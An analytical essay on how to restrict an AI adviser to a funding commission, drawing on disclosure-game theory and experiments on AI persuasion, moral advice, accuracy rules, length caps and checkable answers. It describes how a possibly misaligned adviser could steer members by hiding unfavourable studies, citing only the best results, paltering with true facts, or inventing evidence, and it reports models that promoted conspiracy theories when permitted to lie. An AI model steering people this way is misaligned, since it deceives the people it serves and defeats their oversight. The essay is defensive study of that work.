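Some advisers are restricted to facts that people can verify. They can't say "yes" when the answer is "no", but they can leave things out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box that holds anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can say as little as he likes, but may not lie. If he says that there are at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. So the seller can do no better than to state the exact number.

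Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data. The commission could take the same attitude. If its members know there are twelve studies of B and the adviser reports nine, they should assume the other three are as bad for B as possible. An adviser that wants B funded then does best by reporting all twelve.

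The argument fails if the members don't know what information the adviser has. Milgrom notes that his buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studied company managers who may or may not have information to disclose. They publish good news and hide bad news, because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report.

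An adviser that favours B can hide a low score if the members think it may have found no study. Suppose any study would score B from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the members think there is a one in four chance that the adviser has found none. The adviser will report scores above 33 and stay silent about lower ones. In half of all silences, the adviser has no study and B's expected score is 50, while in the other half it is hiding a score that averages 17. A perfectly rational member therefore treats silence as a score of 33, so an adviser with a score of 5 gains by keeping quiet. If p is the chance that the adviser has found nothing, it can hide any score below 100 × √p / (1 + √p). Even a 1% chance lets it hide scores below 9.

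Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, works out more generally when a reader who expects an adviser to have more evidence should be more sceptical of every message. AI advisers are in some ways easy to be sceptical of, since the members can assume that a system trained on most of the published literature knows about any prominent study. Members may also be able to catch an adviser hiding something. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that investors sometimes learn bad news on their own, and that managers may then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared, which reveals that they had it all along. Members could watch for the same thing when a journalist finds a flaw in B and the adviser promptly produces a reassuring report.

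This helps less with moral considerations, because nobody has a list of them to check an answer against. The members also need to know which way the adviser leans. If it might secretly favour either programme, they can't tell whether a missing fact would have hurt A or B. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a reader may be able to rely on a single interested source if she reasons strategically and is well informed about both the subject and the source's preferences. A commission that worries about an adviser's hidden aims is not well informed about its preferences.

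Limits on length can make omissions worse. In a variation on his model, Milgrom lets the buyer take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable. The buyer can no longer assume the worst about unreported data, because the limit forces the salesman to leave some out. She can infer only that those data are no better than the least favourable item she saw.

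Suppose there are twenty studies of B, and the adviser, which may cite three, accurately reports the three highest scores: 95, 90 and 86. A member who takes these as typical will think that B scores about 90. A member who knows about the other seventeen studies, and assumes that their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 86, will estimate the average of all twenty at about 50. The designer could help by requiring the adviser to state how many studies exist, or by choosing the three at random.

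### Rival advisers

The commission might instead consult a second adviser that wants A funded. If the pro-B adviser follows the 3-in-7 rule, every "yes" leaves the members at exactly 50%, and the rival needs only a little bad news to push them below that. The pro-B adviser can protect itself only by giving the members a belief that its rival can't shift, and the safest such belief is certainty. So it tells the truth, and B gets funded 30% of the time. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that competition tends to increase the information that readers receive. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) shows that rival senders, each promoting their own proposal, disclose more as their number grows, and disclose everything in the limit. Wu and Ye also found that two competing senders revealed more in total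 than one did.

Collina and colleagues prove that several misaligned AI advisers can serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned one if her interests are close to some weighted average of theirs, so the advisers' interests need not be exactly opposed. In their example, a doctor consults medical AIs made by different drug companies. Each AI aims to help the patient recover but is biased towards its own company's drug, and these biases cancel out when every company takes part.

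They also tested whether such an average is likely to exist. They had a language model play a human judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, and created 100 AI advisers by rewording the same instructions. The best weighted mix of the advisers matched the "human" much more closely than any single adviser did. But the rewordings all started from the right instructions, so the advisers erred in different directions around the right answer. If every adviser on the market leans towards B, no mix of them will correct that.

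Competition between advisers has other limits as a safeguard. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that each sender can choose any signal, however closely it tracks what the others send, but a restricted adviser lacks that freedom. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is generally not enough to protect an unsophisticated reader, although it helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that a reader can even be worse off with more advisers when disclosing verifiable facts is costly, because each adviser may disclose less when others are also informing her.

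### What a designer can compute beforehand

Before anyone asks a question, a designer can count the possible combinations of answers and add up the money or lives that depend on them. The designer can also calculate the most an adviser could steer a given reader. For example, if a committee starts out believing with probability p that option B works, and funds B only when that probability is at least t, an adviser whose rule for answering is known can get B funded at most p/t of the time, or always if p is already at least t.

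| Members' starting belief | Ceiling if they fund B at 50% | Ceiling if they fund B at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% |
| 45% | 90% | 50% |

Members are easiest to steer when they are already nearly persuaded, so a restriction that seems adequate for a sceptical commission may do little for a divided one. A higher threshold for funding helps a great deal. If members fund B only when they are at least 90% sure it works, an adviser that wants B funded can rarely say "yes" when B would fail, and members who start out 30% sure end up choosing correctly 97% of the time. But they must commit to the threshold in advance, since a member who hears "yes" and now thinks B has a 70% chance of working will want to fund it. They will also turn down good programmes whenever an honest adviser is only 80% sure.

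Both p and t are facts about the members, and on a moral question they may not have settled values for either. The ceiling also assumes that they know the adviser's rule. Suppose instead that they think the adviser is probably honest, but might be one that always says "yes". When they hear "yes", the chance that B works is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − h)),

where h is their confidence that the adviser is honest. This reaches 50% when h is 4/7, or about 57%. So the adviser doesn't need blind trust. If the members are 57% sure that it is honest and it isn't, it can get B funded every time with one word.

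## Whether a verdict without reasons persuades less

The 57% figure is based on the assumption that members treat a "yes" as evidence. Real people might ignore a machine that gives no reasons, in which case a rule against argument would remove most of an adviser's influence. Psychologists have tested this by giving people the same moral advice with and without a justification. In the two largest of the experiments described here, the justification made no detectable difference.

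### Advice about the bridge

*The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice, but that the advice influenced people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% of the participants said the advice had not affected their answers.

Those participants might have been responding to ChatGPT's arguments, so the same researchers ran a larger experiment in May 2023, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). They asked 1,269 people about the bridge version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument, attributed to either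 ChatGPT or a human moral adviser, which made eight groups of about 160 people. The four groups told that the advice came from ChatGPT answered as follows.

| Advice | Endorsed pushing when advised to push | Endorsed pushing when advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Verdict alone | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The bare verdict moved people 11 points more than the reasoned advice did, but a difference that large could easily be chance in groups of this size. Participants found the reasoned advice more plausible but didn't follow it more often, and the same was true when they thought a human had written it.

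*Justification optional*, the published version of the paper, suggests that advice may offer an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone torn between killing one person and letting five die may welcome anything that settles the matter, and a verdict settles it as well as an argument does. Wolff reaches a similar conclusion in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg. Across four studies, AI and human advice had about the same effect on moral decisions, and people readily used the AI's advice to save effort.

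Voting can magnify such an effect. Suppose the commission has nine members who vote independently and are as torn between A and B as these participants were about pushing. If the adviser says "B", each member has a 77% chance of voting for B, and B wins a majority about 96% of the time. If it says "A", B wins less than 4% of the time. A real commission would debate before voting, and its members would probably be harder to sway than online volunteers, but a verdict could decide the outcome without swaying all of them.

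### Advice about a laptop

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary choices than whether to push someone off a bridge. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

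In the first of three experiments, 189 people read four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Those who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. The effect did not differ detectably between advice attributed to ChatGPT and advice attributed to a philosopher with a PhD, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The second experiment tested whether an adviser's record matters. First, 490 people tried "AdviceAI", which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the helpful version's at 38. Everyone then received sensible-sounding advice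 on a dilemma they had already answered. Their answers shifted by an average of 18.5 points, and people who had seen the useless version shifted about as much as the others.

In the third experiment, with 663 people, AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option, and the researchers varied whether it gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Because people might be more impressed by a longer text, the researchers padded the verdict without reasons with a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make it about as long as the other versions.

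The verdict without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Judging by the averages, the version with good reasons moved them roughly 10 points, but the 3-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. Absurd reasons, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels, moved answers about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and advise caution about it.

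AdviceAI's record did not matter, and good reasons worked no better than none, which suggests that participants were neither deferring to it as an authority nor being persuaded by its reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer case by case. They look at each piece of advice just long enough to see that nothing is obviously wrong with it, then follow it because the AI recommended it. People often treat AI-written code the same way, running it after a quick glance to see whether it works.

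This reading goes a little beyond the results, because equal shifts can have different causes. Some participants may have found the good reasons convincing while others deferred to the verdict, and those who saw good reasons were more likely to say the advice had made them rethink. The padding also mentioned the $300 offer again, which is a reason to sell online. But a designer mainly needs to know how far the verdict moves people, and here it moved them nearly as far without reasons. The participants had also recorded their own answers before they saw the advice, so forming a view first did not stop them from changing it.

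### When reasons and conversation add influence

Both sets of experiments compared a verdict with a few sentences of argument. An unrestricted adviser can also reply to objections, and Jones and colleagues tested what conversation adds. In one of their experiments, 420 students received advice on five puzzles. Some discussed the puzzles with the AI, and the rest saw only a one-line answer without explanation. The fifth puzzle was always one that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI always recommended the wrong answer.

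| AI's record on the first four puzzles | Students learned the correct answers as they went? | Gave up their own correct answer after a conversation | Gave it up after a one-line verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of the students abandoned a correct and confident answer after a conversation with the adviser, and 17% did so after a one-line verdict with no explanation. Limiting the adviser to a verdict therefore removed more than half of its influence, but 17% is still well above the roughly 3% that Jones and colleagues estimate would have switched by chance.

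The restriction also made it harder for students to tell good advice from bad. On the first four puzzles, students who disagreed with the AI and got no feedback switched to its answer after a conversation 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. After one-line verdicts, they switched 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Conversation seems to have given students something to test that the verdicts did not. Jones and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, and an AI that was right on one puzzle was right on all four, so its growing record may explain part of the gap.

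Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons add influence on moral questions too. They presented 165 people with 18 dilemmas from the trolley family. One group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, and heard four of them before answering. Two other groups first heard what they believed was an AI, but was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. One of these groups heard only the AI's answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave an answer that went against common moral opinion. People conformed much more to the AI when it gave a justification than when it didn't (a difference of 0.8 standard deviations). With a justification, they conformed to it about as much as people did to the actors. In interviews, some people who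 had heard only the AI's answers said that it was undertrained.

Each of these groups had only about 40 people, and the researchers did not match the length of the messages. But the result may be compatible with the other moral experiments. Venerina and colleagues chose answers that most participants would reject, whereas a decent person could go either way on the laptop. A bare verdict may be enough to persuade someone who is undecided, but someone with a firm conviction needs a reason to give it up. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants were harder to persuade the more confident they were. When students felt unsure about the final puzzle and received no feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times.

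None of these experiments varied both the strength of people's moral convictions and the presence of reasons, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, verdicts persuade most on the questions people are most likely to bring to an adviser, since people have less need to ask about matters they are already certain about.

### Hypothetical choices, single messages and older models

People lose nothing by moving a slider, and they may act differently when they have something to lose. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They gave an average of £25.80 after chatting with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after chatting with another person and £30.40 with no advice, differences that could be due to chance. However, the researchers had not told the AI to favour either side,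 and in 87% of the conversations it affirmed what the person was already inclined to do. When the researchers put the decision to the same model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tries, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37. The experiment shows that an accommodating adviser did not noticeably change how people acted, but it gives little evidence about an adviser that is trying to steer them.

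The moral experiments also involved only one piece of advice, or a short series in a single session, while people may consult the same chatbot for months. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations, some more than 200 exchanges long, in which people repeatedly asked an AI whether their choices about money, dating or work were all right. They accepted its moral judgements with replies such as "you're right" and often adopted its standards. In an experiment summarised in *Tailored to you* (2026), people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Both studies suggest that deference continues outside the laboratory, though neither compares verdicts with arguments.

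The age of the models matters more for this comparison. Krügel and colleagues used ChatGPT output from early 2023, and Landes and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A stronger model would probably argue better and gain more influence from being allowed to argue, so banning argument might remove more influence today than these experiments suggest. A one-word verdict's influence depends much less on how well the model writes, and may grow as people come to think of AI as more capable. None of these experiments compares a long conversation with a current model on a moral question to a bare verdict from the same model, which is the comparison that would settle the matter for the commission.

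### Allowing verdicts while banning argument

A rule that allows verdicts but not arguments would protect the commission from some kinds of influence. The adviser could not flatter the members, for example, and in Jones and colleagues' conversations flattery in the adviser's first message was the only tactic that predicted success. It also could not wear them down with one reply after another. But the members would still receive the recommendation, and in the two largest moral experiments the recommendation accounted for most of the advice's effect.

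Commission members who see only a verdict would also lose the means of rejecting it. Participants in Landes and colleagues' study turned against the advice when they saw absurd reasons for it. Suppose the commission's adviser recommends B because it has counted the same future deaths twice. A member could notice the mistake only by reading the adviser's reasoning. Reading the reasons protects members less against a clever adviser, which would give reasons for a bad recommendation that were plausible enough to pass a quick check.

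Conversation also lets people press an adviser until it backs down. The AIs in Jones and colleagues' experiments backed down in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. But the newer model, GPT-5, never backed down in 702 conversations, so members can't count on getting a strong adviser to do so.

Reasons also help people choose whom to consult. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people read replies from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas and said which they would rather ask. In 40% of cases they picked the adviser that argued from the participant's values but recommended the choice those values opposed. They picked it more often than advisers that recommended the favoured choice, whatever reasons those advisers gave. With verdicts alone, people could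 not tell an adviser that shares their values from one that happens to agree with them.

Staying on guard may not protect members from a bare recommendation. Participants in these experiments were poor judges of their own deference, and noticing that an adviser was unreliable did not always stop them from following it. Students who had learned that Jones and colleagues' always-wrong AI was wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still followed it 61% of the time on a puzzle they were unsure about. A designer should therefore assume that a bare recommendation can decide a question that divides the members. Giving members material to weigh instead of a recommendation would address the problem more directly, though the choice of material can steer them too.

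## What happens when an adviser gives only facts, or says less

Suppose the commission lets its adviser supply only facts about the two programmes, with no recommendations. Members would then have to weigh those facts themselves. But the largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that an AI changes opinions most effectively by supplying facts, so this rule would still allow the adviser's most persuasive method. The commission could make that method less persuasive by requiring every claim to be accurate or by capping how much the adviser says, and researchers have tested both measures.

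### Why facts persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked with the model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The model always argued for a side the researchers had chosen.

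The researchers also gave each model one of eight instructions on how to argue. Some came from political campaigning, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's own moral values. One just told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and another told it to present many facts and much evidence. Models told to use facts were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

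The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations and found 466,769. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all combinations of model, training and instruction. The experiment varied the instructions, not the number of claims directly, so something else that changed with the instructions could account for part of this association.

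Models can start making dense factual arguments without anyone asking for them. In one experiment, a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. With the openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and also increased the number of claims.

The more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, people's views moved 15.9 points and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

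The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, however. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims added no detectable persuasion beyond what the total number of claims predicted. A model that must produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run short of good ones. If so, a fact-checker could remove every false claim and leave much of the influence in place.

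### A cap on length and speed

If persuasion grows with the number of claims, a designer can limit how many claims the adviser has room to make. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in experiments with champion debaters. The experiments covered ten British policy questions and took place entirely in text, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The 56 debaters chose the questions and did about eight hours of paid research, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater typically sent 54 words after a minute and a half.

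Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' own pace, about 50 words and 92 seconds a reply, and its lead fell to 0.0. It went from making about 37 claims per conversation to 12. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower out of 100, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only 7 points.

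The capped AI, which matched the best-prepared humans in the experiment, still moved people about 9.7 points, compared with about 13.9 for the unrestricted AI, so roughly 70% of the effect remained. The researchers limited the AI's word count and slowed its replies at the same time, so nobody knows how much each limit contributed. Slower replies give people time to think of objections, so a designer who copies only the word limit may get a smaller reduction.

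Word limits are also hard to enforce with instructions alone. The models followed an instruction to write 51 words so loosely that the researchers had to adjust the target every day to get the right average. A firm limit needs software that counts the words and rejects replies that are too long.

Limiting the number of claims might work better than limiting the number of words, since claims predicted persuasion better. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the AI had no detectable advantage over humans.

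Each extra claim seems to add less persuasion than the one before. The capped AI moved people 9.7 points with 12 claims, and the unrestricted one used 25 more claims to move them 4.2 points further. On a logarithmic curve through those two results, each halving of the number of claims reduces the effect by about 2.6 points, so the commission would have to allow only one or two claims per conversation to reduce it to 2 points. This rough calculation attributes the whole reduction to the number of claims and extends the curve well below anything the researchers tested, but it suggests that 50 words a reply is a loose cap.

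### A rule against false claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested an accuracy rule on questions where the truth is mostly clear. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. An AI then argued for or against it. Fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false.

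Researchers allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence in one experiment, then told it to use only "accurate and truthful arguments" in the next.

| Instruction to GPT-4o | False claims when promoting the theory | Belief after the AI argued for the theory | Belief after the AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | 23% | Up 11.9 points | Down 12.9 points |
| Accurate claims only | 6% | Up 4.6 points | Down 11.0 points |

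The rule cut the AI's power to promote conspiracy theories by more than half but barely reduced its power to argue against them. This is close to what a designer would want, since the rule weakened the adviser mainly when it argued for something false.

Part of the drop happened because the model didn't try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points.

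For the commission, 64% is probably the better guide. A model looking for accurate evidence that the moon landing was faked finds very little, and a great deal against it. A model arguing for either Programme A or Programme B will find plenty of support, so accurate facts would not push it to change sides. Even 64% may be too low for moral questions, because a shortage of true supporting facts probably also weakened the arguments for conspiracy theories.

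The rule also depends on the model following it and distinguishing true claims from false ones. This experiment used one model, and the researchers did not preregister it separately. In a later experiment, they gave four newer models permission to lie. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories instead of promoting them, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the theories and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Between 41% and 89% of their claims were false, depending on the model. Claude made the fewest false claims of the three and raised belief at least as much as the others.

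People are unlikely to notice when an adviser breaks a facts-only rule. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Misleading people with true statements

An adviser that can't state falsehoods can still mislead with true statements. Costello and colleagues think this explains why the AI could still promote conspiracy theories under the accuracy rule. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Even without the rule, when GPT-4o promoted a theory and was allowed to invent evidence, the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average.

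An adviser that wants B funded might tell the commission three true things: the agency that criticised B has withdrawn its report, every review of B's budget has approved it, and B's chief engineer has already prevented two disasters. But the agency may have withdrawn its report to add worse figures, the reviews may have looked only at the accounts, and the earlier disasters may have been of a different kind. If so, the members would still know almost nothing about whether B works.

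Corrections also work less well against paltering. In the conspiracy experiments, people who had talked with the promoting AI learned that it might have misled them, and a second AI then rebutted its false claims. With standard GPT-4o, their belief in the conspiracy fell slightly below its starting level. When an adviser misleads using only true statements, a corrector has no false claims to rebut and must instead supply the missing context, which requires knowing that it exists.

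In Jones and colleagues' puzzle experiments, an AI that was free to lie made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading but technically true statements, known as paltering, in 37%. An accuracy rule would block the false statements, but an adviser trying to steer people might then make more of the misleading ones. Conversations with misleading statements had about 1.6 times the odds of success after accounting for other tactics, although opening messages alone showed no such link.

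A model may also slant true facts without being told to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 models six stipulated facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, in each of 160 scenarios. Each model wrote a neutral summary and then another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a university that wants more students to enrol. The models rarely dropped unfavourable facts when they had a goal, but they tended to put favourable facts earlier and to use wording that suited the institution. The study measured the summaries, not their effect on readers. Its results are also weak evidence about an adviser that chooses from thousands of facts, because an omission from a list of six is much easier to notice.

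### Informing people without trying to persuade them

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether an AI adviser has less influence when it isn't instructed to persuade. Their two experiments had 2,193 participants in total, all of whom already believed a conspiracy theory and rated its likelihood at about 80 out of 100 on average. In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote three replies to each person, and the researchers varied its instructions.

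| Instruction to GPT-4 | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade, using evidence | 1,226 | 26 | 10.9 points |
| Inform people about the evidence | 1,340 | 33 | 11.6 points |
| Persuade as briefly as possible | 588 | 18 | 13.8 points |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 829 | 7 | 3.8 points |

Only the last instruction made a detectable difference. The informing AI put less effort into building rapport than the persuading one, but it gave more facts and changed beliefs about as much. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not make it detectably less persuasive either.

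The smallest difference these comparisons could reliably detect was about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the effect. The informing AI was also instructed to explain what the evidence showed about the theory as a whole, so it gave people a conclusion as well as facts. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can persuade without having that goal, but not what effect facts have when the adviser draws no conclusion from them. With a conspiracy theory, the conclusion may be obvious anyway, but the commission's members could read thirty accurate facts about A and B and still disagree about what follows.

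The AI that had to avoid evidence still told people that their theory was false. It used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and belief fell only slightly. This supports the guess that a verdict without reasons can sway undecided people, while people with firm convictions need reasons to change their minds.

In the second experiment, a single message from GPT-5.2 kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that a conversation about politics was 41% or 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, depending on the model, so the message alone kept roughly two-thirds of the effect. Banning follow-up questions would therefore leave an adviser with most of its influence.

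### Why one limit on length worked and another didn't

The cap in the debater experiments cut the AI's influence by 4.2 points, while the instruction to be brief in *Just the Facts* didn't seem to reduce it. Chance alone doesn't explain the difference, because the data on brief replies fit anything from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9, which rules out a loss as large as 4.2.

| Restriction | Claims per conversation | Effect on belief or opinion |
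|---|---|---|
| Political opinions: short replies, sent slowly | 37 → 12 | 13.9 → 9.7 points |
| Conspiracy theories: replies as brief as possible | 26 → 18 | 10.9 → 13.8 points |
| Conspiracy theories: one message, no conversation | 43 → 19 | 13.1 → 10.3 points |

The most important difference is probably how tight the limits were. At about six replies per conversation, the capped AI wrote roughly 350 words, over 80% fewer than the unrestricted AI's 1,900 or so. The brief AI wrote only about half as many words as its unrestricted counterpart. Both limited AIs made three or more claims per hundred words, up from about two, so the brief AI made only a third fewer claims in total and the capped AI two-thirds fewer.

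The curve from the debater experiments predicts a loss of about 1.5 points for the brief AI, which is just within the range consistent with the data. It predicts a loss of about 3 points for the single message, close to the 2.8 that Costello and colleagues estimated. This agreement could be a coincidence, since the single message also removed the chance to reply to objections. Still, if a limit's effect depends on how many claims it removes, the results on length conflict less than they first appear to.

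The subject probably matters too. People who believe a conspiracy theory can usually say why, and one good answer to that reason may be enough. In *Just the Facts*, conversations with more specific factual claims did not reduce belief more, and the researchers suggest that the right evidence may matter more than the amount. An opinion on tax or immigration rests on many considerations, so each new fact can shift it a little. The commission's choice between A and B looks more like the political questions, because no single fact would settle it. The debater experiments are therefore the better guide, and they are also the only ones that tested a limit on speed.

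### Effects on actions, and how long they last

Giving people facts is the most effective known way to change their opinions, but not to get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Among eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was one of the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

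Limiting an adviser to facts would therefore reduce its best effect on petition signing by about a third. The commission's vote falls between stating an opinion and signing a petition, since it expresses a judgement but also commits money, so a restriction that works on people's stated views may not work equally well on their votes.

The effect on opinions fades over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after they had talked with an AI or a human persuader. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month.

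Fading gives the commission little protection, because its members will vote while the effect is fresh and can't take the money back when it wears off. It helps more when people can revisit a choice, but it may not help with moral questions that people discuss with the same adviser every few weeks, since nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

### Whether being moved by true facts is a problem

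These experiments all treat a change of mind as influence. One could reasonably object that a good adviser should change people's minds with true and relevant facts. If a member learns that B's method failed in two trials and switches to A, the adviser has helped. On this view, a cap that reduces persuasion by 30% also reduces what people learn, and an accuracy rule is the only restriction worth having.

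The evidence partly supports this. Under the accuracy rule, the AI was almost as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories, and this effect came mostly from the evidence it gave. People who said they were more willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence also changed their minds more, although they answered those questions after the experiment. However, participants who talked with the capped AI felt they had learned less.

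But in these experiments the facts moved people towards whichever side the researchers had assigned GPT-4o to argue. When it was allowed to invent evidence, people who started with similar beliefs ended up about 25 points apart, depending only on which side it argued. With the accuracy rule, the gap was still about 15.5 points. If people had been responding only to the truth about their theories, the two groups should have ended up close together.

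The gap is a better measure of steering than the size of the change. An adviser could move every member of the commission 20 points towards A without steering anyone, if it would have moved them just as far towards A had it secretly preferred B. An adviser that states only true facts can still steer, because it chooses which ones to mention. In theory, members could allow for the missing facts if they knew what the adviser had to choose from, but participants in these experiments seem to have discounted one-sided arguments too little.

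Moral questions weaken the objection further, because people have to agree on what is relevant. The age of the thousand people whom Programme A would save is a fact, but whether it should affect the decision is a moral question. An adviser that mentions their age suggests that it should, and a rule requiring accuracy can't prevent this.

No experiment described here combined an accuracy rule with a tight cap. If the two worked independently, and the adviser never changed sides, about 45% of its influence would remain (0.64 × 0.70). A tighter cap should reduce this further. But an adviser limited to one or two claims per conversation would be a poor source of facts. One trying to steer the commission would also choose the true claims that best served that aim.

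## Requiring answers that can be checked without trusting the adviser

An accuracy rule works only if someone can tell when the adviser breaks it, and participants in the persuasion experiments mostly couldn't. A stricter rule would allow only answers that can be checked.

Requiring checkable answers is often practical because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 divisions if the primes are tried in order, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

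Suppose the commission has forty small projects to choose from and wants a set that uses up its $20 million budget exactly. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sets, but the members can check the adviser's suggestion by adding up the costs of its projects. They couldn't as easily check a claim that no other set would save more lives, because that claim covers every set the adviser left out. An adviser that favored one region could suggest a set that passes the budget check without mentioning another that would save more lives.

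### What each check costs

| Answer | Who or what checks it | Cost | How it can pass and still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A small program | Computer time, and an expert to read the statement | The theorem isn't the one the reader has in mind, or she rejects a premise |
| Code | Running it | Writing tests, and a sealed-off computer | It fails on a case nobody tried |
| Forecast | Waiting | Time, and many forecasts | Too few events happen to reveal an error |
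| Empirical claim | Someone who reads the source | Minutes to days per claim | Other sources disagree |
| Calculation | Anyone who redoes it | Minutes | The sum is right but counts the wrong things |
| Moral claim | Nothing that people agree on | Unknown | Members have only their own judgement to go on |

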